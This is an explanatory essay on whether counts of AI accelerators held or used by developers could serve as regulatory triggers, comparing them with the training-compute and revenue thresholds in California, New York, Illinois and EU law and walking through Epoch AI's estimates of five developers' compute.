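# Compute inventories as a measure of AI developers' capability

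## Why regulators measure the developer

A compute inventory lists the specialised chips that a company uses to build and run artificial intelligence, including their type, number and location, and who holds or uses them. Regulators are interested in these inventories because they want to know which companies can build the most powerful AI systems before those systems are built. Chips are physical objects that can be inspected before a model exists, and a leading developer needs a great many of them, which are expensive and slow to install. It remains an open question whether a count of chips shows how capable a developer is, and whether it does so better than the obvious alternative, the amount the developer spends.

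### Chips, training and inference

The chips in question are AI accelerators, which manufacturers build for the arithmetic that AI models need in bulk. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. Accelerators supply compute, or computing power, which can refer to either a rate or a total. The rate is how many operations a developer's chips can perform each second. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The total is the number of operations in a finished job, such as training a model, and engineers usually state it in floating-point operations (FLOP).

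A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters, called weights, until the model does well on a large body of data. The total computation used to train a model is its training compute. Running the finished model to answer a query or carry out a task is called inference. Many accelerators can do both training and inference, and developers also use them for experiments that never lead to a product, so a chip count alone does not show what the chips are being used for.

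### Two kinds of trigger

Any regulation needs a trigger, a condition that determines who has to comply. A model-based trigger depends on a property of one model, such as its training compute, and places duties on whoever made that model. A developer-based trigger depends on a property of the company, such as its size or budget, and the duties can then cover all the company's risky activities. American law has long used both approaches. Drug regulation is based on the individual drug, while many rules for banks and insurers are based on the firm.

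In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that rules for the most advanced AI should start from the firm. They begin with California's SB 1047, a failed 2024 bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and, after an amendment, only those whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. No research had found that danger begins at 10^26. Most supporters defended the number as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

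The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they have more inference compute per question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Part of the new generation's improvement came from inference compute, which the threshold did not measure.

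Training compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers once spent roughly 99 per cent of it on the first long run over internet text; by 2025 industry observers estimated that later stages used 10 to 20 per cent. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to settle. Does the compute that produced synthetic training data count? Does a failed run count, or a run that the developer restarted from a checkpoint? If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a new model with far less compute, is the new model covered too? Each question has several defensible answers, and a developer near the threshold has a reason to prefer the one that keeps it below.

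Some risks also do not come from any single model. A developer may protect an algorithmic secret so poorly that a foreign state steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It may run hundreds of small models in parallel as one system, with each model well under any threshold. Or it may own two models that are dangerous when used together, such as a skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with plenty.

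Ball and Ramakrishnan see several obstacles to laws that name dangerous abilities directly instead of relying on proxies. Researchers still dispute which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them. These abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. If finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers also have an incentive not to look for one. Much of the purpose of early regulation is to find out what the risks are, so it makes little sense for the law to apply only after someone has identified them.

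Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their proposal. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. They reply that courts and regulators already have tools for this, such as the common-control tests of banking law, and that such a split would be easy to notice with so few firms at the frontier. The second, more serious objection is that if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a rule for the largest firms will not cover those developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and admit that they have no very good answer, but they hold that the largest firms would still need rules of their own.

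The argument makes a good case for regulating the developer, but it gives much less guidance on which measure should determine the developers covered. Its proponents' sample clause uses $1 billion a year of spending on AI research and development. They expect such figures to need revision less often than model thresholds, but offer no data to support this. Little in their reasoning favours dollars over chips. Their main complaint against training compute is that it leaves out inference and that it is unclear how to count failed runs and synthetic data. All of that work runs on accelerators, so a hardware count would at least include the chips used for it.

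### The triggers now in law

The statutes that legislatures have since passed mix the two approaches.

| Jurisdiction | Threshold for the model | Threshold for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | More than 10^26 operations in training | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | In force |
| New York | Same | Same | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same | Same | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
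| European Union | More than 10^25 FLOP in training | None | In force |

California's SB 53 covers developers based on the compute used to train a single model, then places additional duties on those with high revenue. Under the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish a short report with each new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its own models. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a design as a sensible intermediate step.

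The act also settles one question about what to count, since compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is included in the threshold of 10^26 operations. The definition does not mention failed runs or synthetic data.

New York initially measured developers by their spending on compute, but switched to revenue before its law took effect. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version that the governor signed in December 2025 required a frontier model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, and defined a large developer as one that had trained such a model and spent more than $100 million on compute in aggregate. A lower floor of $5 million applied to models that a developer had distilled, that is, trained to imitate a larger frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California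 Makeover* (2026) instead gives $5 million as the floor for any single frontier model. On 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed an amendment that removed the spending test. The replacement text in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's two thresholds almost word for word.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two numbers and adds a yearly independent audit for large frontier developers. The states have so far avoided the patchwork of training compute definitions that Ball and Ramakrishnan had worried about, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard. A federal bill, the FRONTIER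 Act, would also start at 10^26 operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), but one of its two sponsors was still rewriting it in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

The European Union's AI Act applies its compute threshold to individual models. *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. This presumption does not depend on the company's size or revenue. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

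None of these thresholds counts the hardware a developer holds, although an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, asked for reports on large computing clusters. A threshold on a single training run is a poor measure of that hardware. A hundred thousand H100s running at their 8-bit peak would perform 10^26 operations in about six days. Real training runs well below that peak, but even at a fifth of it the same chips could reach the threshold a dozen times a year. A company that reached it once, by training slowly on a small cluster, would meet the same threshold, while one that had filled several data centres with accelerators but not yet begun a large run would not meet any of the American states' thresholds.

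### Three senses of capability

Calling a developer "capable" can mean that its best current model is good, that it can build a better one, or that it can run models on a large scale. People often conflate these in everyday talk because the best-known companies tend to fit all three descriptions. An invented company, Larkfield, shows how a developer can fit some but not others.

Suppose a developer called Larkfield releases the best model in the world in spring. It trained the model on 50,000 rented accelerators, but the lease has ended and it has kept only 2,000, which is enough to serve a few customers but not to train a successor or serve a large public. By autumn, investors have paid for 150,000 new accelerators. Rivals have overtaken the old model, so Larkfield ranks lower by the quality of its current model, but its ability to build a better one is now among the highest in the world.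 A year later, it signs a contract to supply an assistant to 100 million people and moves 140,000 of the chips to inference. It now runs models at an enormous scale, and its training capacity has shrunk to a fraction of what it was, though it owns the same chips as before and could move them back.

Which meaning of capability matters depends on the harm a regulator is worried about. If the regulator fears that a model will help someone make a biological weapon, the quality of the best current model matters most. A regulator worried about a sudden leap, for example from a developer that uses AI to automate its own research, needs to know what the developer could build next. If the danger comes from very many copies working at once, the number of copies the developer can run matters most.

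The American thresholds capture some of these meanings better than others. The 10^26 threshold applies to a model that the developer has trained or is training. Revenue roughly tracks scale of use, with a year's lag. Neither shows much about what a developer could build next. In its autumn of heavy investment and few customers, Larkfield would be a frontier developer under California law but not a large one. It would be exempt from the heavier duties when its next model was the main concern.

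### Four tests of a proxy

A proxy is a quantity that stands in for one that nobody can observe directly. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the law routinely uses proxies, so a measure is not objectionable just because it is one. A proxy's value depends on four things: whether it tracks capability, how early it changes, whether an outsider can check it, and what happens to it once people have a reason to change it.

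A recital (a passage explaining the reasons for a law) in the EU's AI Act says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and that regulators should adjust them as algorithms and hardware improve (text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A measure may predict capability in one sense but not in another, so any test of the measure has to specify which sense it uses. A measure may also work for most developers but fail for an exception, as training compute did with o1-mini.

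The current triggers differ in how early they can be known. Annual revenue describes the previous year, while training compute is known sooner because a developer has to reserve the chips in advance. For that reason, the EU requires a provider to give notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. California's act directs a state department to review its definitions every year and to favour ones that let a company know, before it starts training, whether the law will cover it.

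The same review must favour definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, about nine months after the release of o1, the public still did not know whether that model's training had crossed 10^26 operations. Revenue is easier to verify because companies keep accounts and auditors examine them.

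The last test is whether a number still describes developers well once legal duties depend on it. It may not, because developers who want to avoid those duties can change the number without changing what they are able to do. A developer can stop a training run just below the threshold, or book revenue in a sister company. California's act closes the second route by including affiliates' revenue, but it does not list resistance to such manoeuvres among the considerations for the yearly review.

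## What a compute inventory counts

Whether a hardware count would do better on these tests depends first on what it includes. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that Google held chips equal to about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025. But Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's leading models, could probably use only about a third of that, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A regulator could reasonably call either figure Google's compute.

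### The fields of an inventory

A compute inventory has a row for each batch of accelerators, with at least six fields: chip type, quantity, site, holder, user and date.

The type matters because accelerators differ widely in speed. Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, holds 200,000 Nvidia chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A Blackwell chip can perform about two and a half times as many operations a second as a Hopper chip. The mixture may also limit the site's uses. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that the mix of chips made Colossus 1 unsuitable for training Grok, the model family of its original operator, xAI.

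Even a simple count requires a rule about what counts as one unit, because Nvidia sells some of its largest systems as cabinets of 72 GPUs. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a public tally of large Nvidia clusters, counts each cabinet as 72 chips.

If an inventory records the site where chips are held, an inspector can visit it, but there is little public data on chip locations. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without trying to say which country the chips are in, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

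The date of a chip count is of little use without a record of whether the chips were on order, delivered or in operation. Delivered chips may not yet be installed. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, once took about three months to install hardware after delivery, and later cut this to weeks. Overheating racks delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025. Buyers announce orders much earlier still. For Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, Air Street Press counted 100,128 GPUs in operation at 1 July 2026, 308,640 being installed and 1.66 million that buyers had only announced. A count that included the announcements would be about twenty times as large as one limited to working chips.

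Public sources can disagree about whether the same hardware is running. Air Street Press listed roughly 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, a newer site near Memphis, as still being installed in July. Epoch AI estimates that two batches of 110,000 were running there by April.

An inventory counts all the chips a developer has on a given day, not just those it bought that year. A developer's stock at the end of a year equals its stock at the start, plus the chips it gained, minus those it retired, sold or handed back when a lease ended. When growth is very fast, the stock and the year's additions can be close in size. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI rises from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million a year later, so chips gained during 2025 made up nearly four-fifths of the final figure. The gap widens when growth slows, because a company that buys nothing for a year still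 has its old chips.

Purchases also miss anything a developer rents. Larkfield's purchase records would show neither its 50,000 rented accelerators nor their loss when the lease ended.

The same distinction between flow and stock applies to the world's supply. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the flow, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the stock, the total computing power available, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Only the second period includes the 2023 surge in sales, which explains at least part of the gap.

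### From a list to a single figure

Analysts need a common unit to compare inventories because chips differ in performance. The unit in widest public use is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) weights each type of chip by its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second, divided by the H100's peak of 1,979 trillion. A dense rate excludes the speed-up that some chips get from skipping zeros. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate instead.

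The compute stock is the number of chips of each type times the weight of that type, summed over all types:

S = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + nₖwₖ

Here S is the compute stock in H100e, k is the number of chip types, and nᵢ and wᵢ are the number and weight of chips of type i.

Suppose a developer uses four types of chip. Amazon's Trainium2 performs at most 1,299 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its weight is 1,299 ÷ 1,979, or 0.66. Google's TPUv7 has a weight of about 2.3, and Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, has a weight of 2.53.

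| Chip | Number | Weight | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 66,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 50,000 | 2.3 | 115,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40,000 | 2.53 | 101,200 |
| Total | 290,000 | | 382,200 |

The developer has 290,000 chips and a compute stock of about 382,000 H100e. Its Trainium2 chips make up more than a third of the count but only about a sixth of the stock. A threshold based on the number of chips would therefore most restrict developers with many slow chips, and it would be easy to avoid by switching to faster ones. If this developer replaced its 100,000 H100s with 40,000 more GB200s, it would have 60,000 fewer chips and slightly more compute.

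Summing also discards information. A developer with 382,000 H100s in one building would have the same stock as this one, whose chips might be spread across twenty sites and belong to three owners. The weights are peak rates, and Epoch AI does not estimate how busy the chips are. A single weight also doesn't suit every task. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same period.

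### Whose chips count

A developer may own its chips, rent them or receive a share of its parent company's. A cloud company may also run the developer's models on chips that the developer does not control. Each arrangement complicates an inventory in a different way.

Owning is the simplest of these and, among independent developers, the rarest. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, xAI was the only major one that owned most of the compute it used, and that was before the rocket company SpaceX acquired it. (The developer is now called SpaceXAI.)

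OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic's contracts became clearer in October 2026, when it published its IPO prospectus, or S-1. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers, alongside deals for Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

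Some of these leases come close to ownership. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes five-year equipment leases for TPUs from the chip company Broadcom, which Anthropic cannot leave except on default. Under a new scheme, Anthropic Direct, outside partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the compute inside. A statute would have to settle who "holds" such a chip.

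The agreement with SpaceX is much easier to cancel. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either side can do so on 90 days' notice. Although both are rented, a chip on a five-year lease is much stronger evidence of what a developer will be able to train next year than a chip that could be gone in three months. An inventory could show this difference by recording each lease's end date and notice period.

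Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, Meta's AI division, draw on the fleets of their parent companies. Google rents part of its hardware to outside customers, Anthropic among them, and uses more for advertising, search and other products. Meta needs a great deal of compute for the recommender systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. When a developer rents chips, a contract records what it has bought. A parent's allocation need not leave any such record, and the line may be unclear even to insiders. Epoch AI is unsure, for example, how much of DeepMind's research supports Google's ordinary business. A regulator who could demand every internal record would still have to decide whether the chips that write AI summaries for Google's search page belong in DeepMind's inventory. (Epoch AI includes them.)

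Cloud companies also sell access to models that other firms developed. For example, a customer can use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon, which runs it on its own chips. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the compute and booked only 20 per cent of the revenue. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it includes the cloud partner's chips in Anthropic's total and tries to leave them out of OpenAI's.

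Whether partner-run inference is counted changes the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. On Epoch AI's central figures, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Partner-run inference made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's total and may have added up to 25 per cent to OpenAI's. Leaving it out for both developers would raise the ratio to about 1.6, and including it for both could raise it to 1.8. The better definition depends on what a regulator means by capability. OpenAI may be unable to move Microsoft's chips to its own research, so they add little to its ability to build a better model, but they do allow its models to run at a larger scale.

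Colossus 1 shows how far ownership and use can diverge. SpaceX owns the site, but in May 2026 it reportedly leased all of it to Anthropic, a direct competitor of SpaceX's own AI developer. The lease covers more than 220,000 GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e. A count by owner would be the same in June as in April, but in a count by user, the whole site would move from SpaceX's developer to Anthropic. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

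Counting compute by owner and counting it by user give a regulator different lists of companies. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent. A duty based on ownership would fall on Oracle, which mainly rents its compute to others, but would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important developers, because they barely appear in the ownership count. A count of use would identify the developers, but it is harder to compile. A handful of chip makers know roughly what they have sold and to whom, whereas use depends on private contracts and on decisions inside large companies. Use can also cross borders. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave out any compute that Chinese companies rent from data centres elsewhere.

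### How Epoch AI builds its estimates

No leading developer publishes a full inventory, so the best public figures are estimates. Epoch AI has released three datasets, each building on earlier ones. The first covers sales and was introduced on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* draws on financial reports, company statements and analysts' estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and puts the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e.

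By May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the chips sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100e. Not all of them were running. If chips take one quarter to go from sale to service, about 16 million H100e were in operation at that date. If they take two, about 12 million were. This deployment lag matters so much because sales have grown so fast that much of the stock is always new.

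The second dataset, from April 2026, divides the sales among owners. Epoch AI credits Google's TPUs to Google and Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon. Nvidia's sales are harder to divide. Nvidia has said that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch AI reconciles these figures and checks them against the companies' capital spending. It estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta for 13 per cent, and Amazon and Google for 9 per cent each.

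Estimating from sales captures far more chips than adding up known sites. Air Street Press, which tallies individual clusters from public sources, found 460,904 Hopper chips in operation by July 2026, while Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024 alone. Private fleets are much larger than publicly run supercomputers and harder to count. However, an estimate based on sales doesn't show where most of the chips are.

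The third dataset, released in September 2026, estimates how much compute five large American developers use. Epoch AI describes each uncertain quantity as a range, repeatedly draws a value from every range, and reports the median result with the interval that contains the middle 90 per cent of results. Some estimates are much more certain than others because the method used to set the ranges differs by developer.

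Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips starts from electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling between half a quarter and two quarters earlier. For example, if a developer adds 100 megawatts and the matching Nvidia sales are equal numbers of two chips, one needing 1,500 watts when installed and the other 1,000, the estimate is 40,000 chips of each type. The first type uses 60 megawatts and the second uses 40.

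The lag affects the result because newer chips do more with the same power. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s or about 480 GB200s, but the GB200s are worth some 1,210 H100e. A shorter lag therefore means that OpenAI had more Blackwell chips by December 2025 and a larger total stock. It is also uncertain what OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts cover. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent weight to the reading that they refer to computing equipment alone. If they also cover cooling and other overheads, the estimate drops from about 1.74 million H100e to just over 1 million. A separate calculation from reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million, which supports the first reading.

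The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts is a competitor's guess, from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 chips used about half of this power. These chips provide 754 H100e per megawatt and the rest of the fleet provides 977, so the blended rate is 865 and the total is about 1.19 million H100e. As a partial check, Project Rainier, the Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic, had around 700,000 Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e.

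SpaceXAI comes closest of the five to having a public inventory, because it has stated how many chips are at its main sites. Colossus 1 has 276,000 H100e, and the first phase of Colossus 2, with 110,000 GB200s, has 278,000. Epoch AI adds about 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented capacity.

To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI starts with the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned and estimates that 69 per cent, or 3.4 million, was running. Google has said that about half its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other, or 46 per cent of all running compute, about 1.58 million H100e. It uses the same method for Meta, estimating that 1.7 million of the 2.3 million H100e Meta owned was running and that the AI division had perhaps half of that, plus a little rented capacity.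 Epoch AI calls its figure for Meta's split "pretty rough and 'vibe-sy'".

### Five developers in December 2025

| Developer | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% interval | Owned by the developer or its parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Very little |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | About 5 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Very little |
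| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | About 2.3 million |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | About 550,000 |

The usage figures come from Epoch AI's launch announcement. Its documentation gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000 for SpaceXAI, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000. The ownership figures for Google and Meta include delivered chips that were not yet running.

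The intervals support only part of the ranking by median. SpaceXAI's interval is entirely below those of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, even with the higher estimate. It overlaps with Meta's, which is why Epoch AI says only that SpaceXAI was probably fifth. OpenAI and DeepMind could be in either order, and so could Anthropic and Meta. DeepMind's interval is so wide that DeepMind may have had less compute than either Anthropic or Meta.

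Although its intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, Epoch AI considers Anthropic "almost certainly well behind", partly because OpenAI had raised about 50 per cent more money by 2025. The overlap may also overstate the doubt about which company is ahead, because two estimates may share a source of error, as Epoch AI warns about its ownership data. The model for Anthropic borrows its mix of Nvidia chips from the model for OpenAI, so a mistake there would push both figures in the same direction without changing their order.

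A regulator may not need to rank developers, since a threshold only requires knowing which side each one is on. If the threshold had been 500,000 H100e in December 2025, all five intervals would have been above it. At 1 million, OpenAI would have been above, DeepMind just above, and SpaceXAI below, but outsiders could not have told which side Anthropic and Meta were on. Access to company records would resolve most of the doubt about Anthropic, because Anthropic and its suppliers know what chips it uses. The records would help less with Meta and DeepMind until someone defined which of the parent company's work counts as theirs.

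OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after using a larger share for research the year before.

Epoch AI's latest figures for all five developers are for December 2025, and the order may have changed since. Colossus 1 added about 280,000 H100e to Anthropic's compute in May 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier grew by around 200,000 in the first half of the year. These two additions would take Anthropic's median to about 1.67 million, close to OpenAI's level in December, though OpenAI has been growing too. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has been rising about threefold a year, more slowly than Anthropic's. SpaceXAI had around 1.1 million H100e left for its own use by mid-2026, after its lease to Anthropic began but before its lease to Google did.

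Plans for further growth are larger still and much less certain. Some forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to each have five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts in OpenAI's announced contracts, nearly fourteen times what the company was running in December 2025. Anthropic's 318-page prospectus lists four chip families but not the share of each or the total power they draw.

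## How far one accelerator can replace another

Combining Anthropic's four chip families into a single total requires deciding how many chips of one type equal one of another. The formula for compute stock gives each type a fixed weight, which treats accelerators as perfect substitutes. The formula counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100s, whatever the job and whatever other chips the developer has. This is roughly accurate for some pairs of chips, but for others it can reverse the ranking of two developers.

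### Arithmetic and memory

An accelerator's speed depends on how many operations it can do each second and on its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data between its memory and the circuits that do the arithmetic. Engineers use roofline analysis, which Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes, to find out which of the two limits a job. They count the operations the job needs for each byte it reads and compare the result with the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read a byte. According to *Chip Specifications*, a table from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, an H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second, or about 590 operations per byte. Memory bandwidth limits jobs that need fewer operations per byte than that, and arithmetic limits the rest.

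Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, because the chip can read a weight once and apply it to thousands of words of training text. Training also spreads one model over thousands of chips that must exchange results at every step, so it needs fast links between them.

A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight the model uses. If each weight is one byte and the chip is serving a single user, the chip does about two operations per byte it reads, and an H100's arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by batching, which means generating text for many users at once so that the chip can use each weight it reads for all of them.

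### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fit American export limits. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the same figures and puts the H100 at 6.68 times the H20's speed, which is consistent with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The standard H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, less than half the 8 terabytes a second of the "top solution" that Wccftech compares with the H20. An H20 is therefore worth 0.15 of a standard H100 by arithmetic speed and 1.19 by memory bandwidth.

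Suppose one developer has 100,000 H100s and another has 120,000 H20s. The second developer's chips are equivalent to about 18,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput but about 143,000 in memory bandwidth, so it ranks far behind the first developer on one measure and ahead on the other. A threshold of 50,000 H100e would include the second developer only if equivalence were based on bandwidth.

Even for generating text, the right conversion rate between chips depends on how the developer runs them. The table shows the maximum number of tokens per second each chip could produce with a model of 70 billion one-byte weights, ignoring the memory that users' conversations take up.

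| Users in the batch | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 57 | 1.19 |
| 30 | 1,440 | 1,710 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 4,790 | 2,110 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 14,100 | 2,110 | 0.15 |

The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H100's throughput keeps rising until nearly 300. When conversations are short and batches are large, the H20 is therefore as weak at generating text as it is at training.

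Long conversations also favour the H20. A model stores intermediate results from each conversation in a cache in memory, and has to read them again for every new token. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the data read per user. AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, build up very large caches, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that such work now dominates commercial inference traffic. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) claimed that one of Nvidia's three new chips for China, presumably the H20, was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models. That is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, but they wrote before mass production, and the advantage would hold only where memory bandwidth limits speed.

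The value of an H20 also depends on which other chips the developer has, so no fixed weight can be right for every developer. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and then trains on their scores, so one project contains both kinds of work. Suppose the training in a project would take 100 H100s a year, and the memory-limited generation would take 150 H100s a year. A developer with 200 H20s would need about four years to finish the project, the same as a developer with 63 H100s, so each H20 would be worth 0.31 of an H100. A developer with 100 H100s and 100 H20s could use the H20s only for generation and finish in about 14 months, the same as a developer with 219 H100s, so each H20 would be worth 1.19 H100s.

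### Number formats and links

The H20 is an extreme case. A GB200 is worth 2.53 H100s by 8-bit arithmetic and 2.39 by memory bandwidth, so for a fleet of H100s and GB200s it hardly matters which measure a regulator uses. The H200 falls between these cases, with the same peak arithmetic performance as the H100 but 43 per cent more bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA H200 SXM* page. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that arithmetic performance has grown faster than memory bandwidth over the longer run, doubling about every 2.3 years compared with about every 4.1 for bandwidth.

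The number format makes a bigger difference for the newest chips. Chips can do arithmetic faster when they store each number in fewer bits, at some loss of precision. A GB300, a later Blackwell chip, performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second but 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, the H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so newer chips have a larger advantage when a model tolerates that format. A GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s if both use 8 bits, and 7.6 if the GB300 can use 4 bits while the H100 uses 8. Total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules, multiplies the operation rate by the bit length. By that measure, a GB300 running at its 4-bit rate is equivalent to 3.8 H100s.

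This uncertainty also affects comparisons between countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that unrestricted sales of H200s would leave the United States with between 1.2 and 6.7 times as much AI compute as China, depending on the scale of Chinese demand and how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic.

Links between chips matter whenever a model is too large for one chip. Nvidia connects H100s in groups of eight, and each chip can send 450 gigabytes a second to the others in its group. A GB200 cabinet connects 72 chips at twice that speed. Large models often need these links even to generate text. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* compared public benchmark results for DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. On every system built from groups of eight GPUs, performance leveled off as more chips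 were added beyond one group, because chips had to wait for data from other chips.

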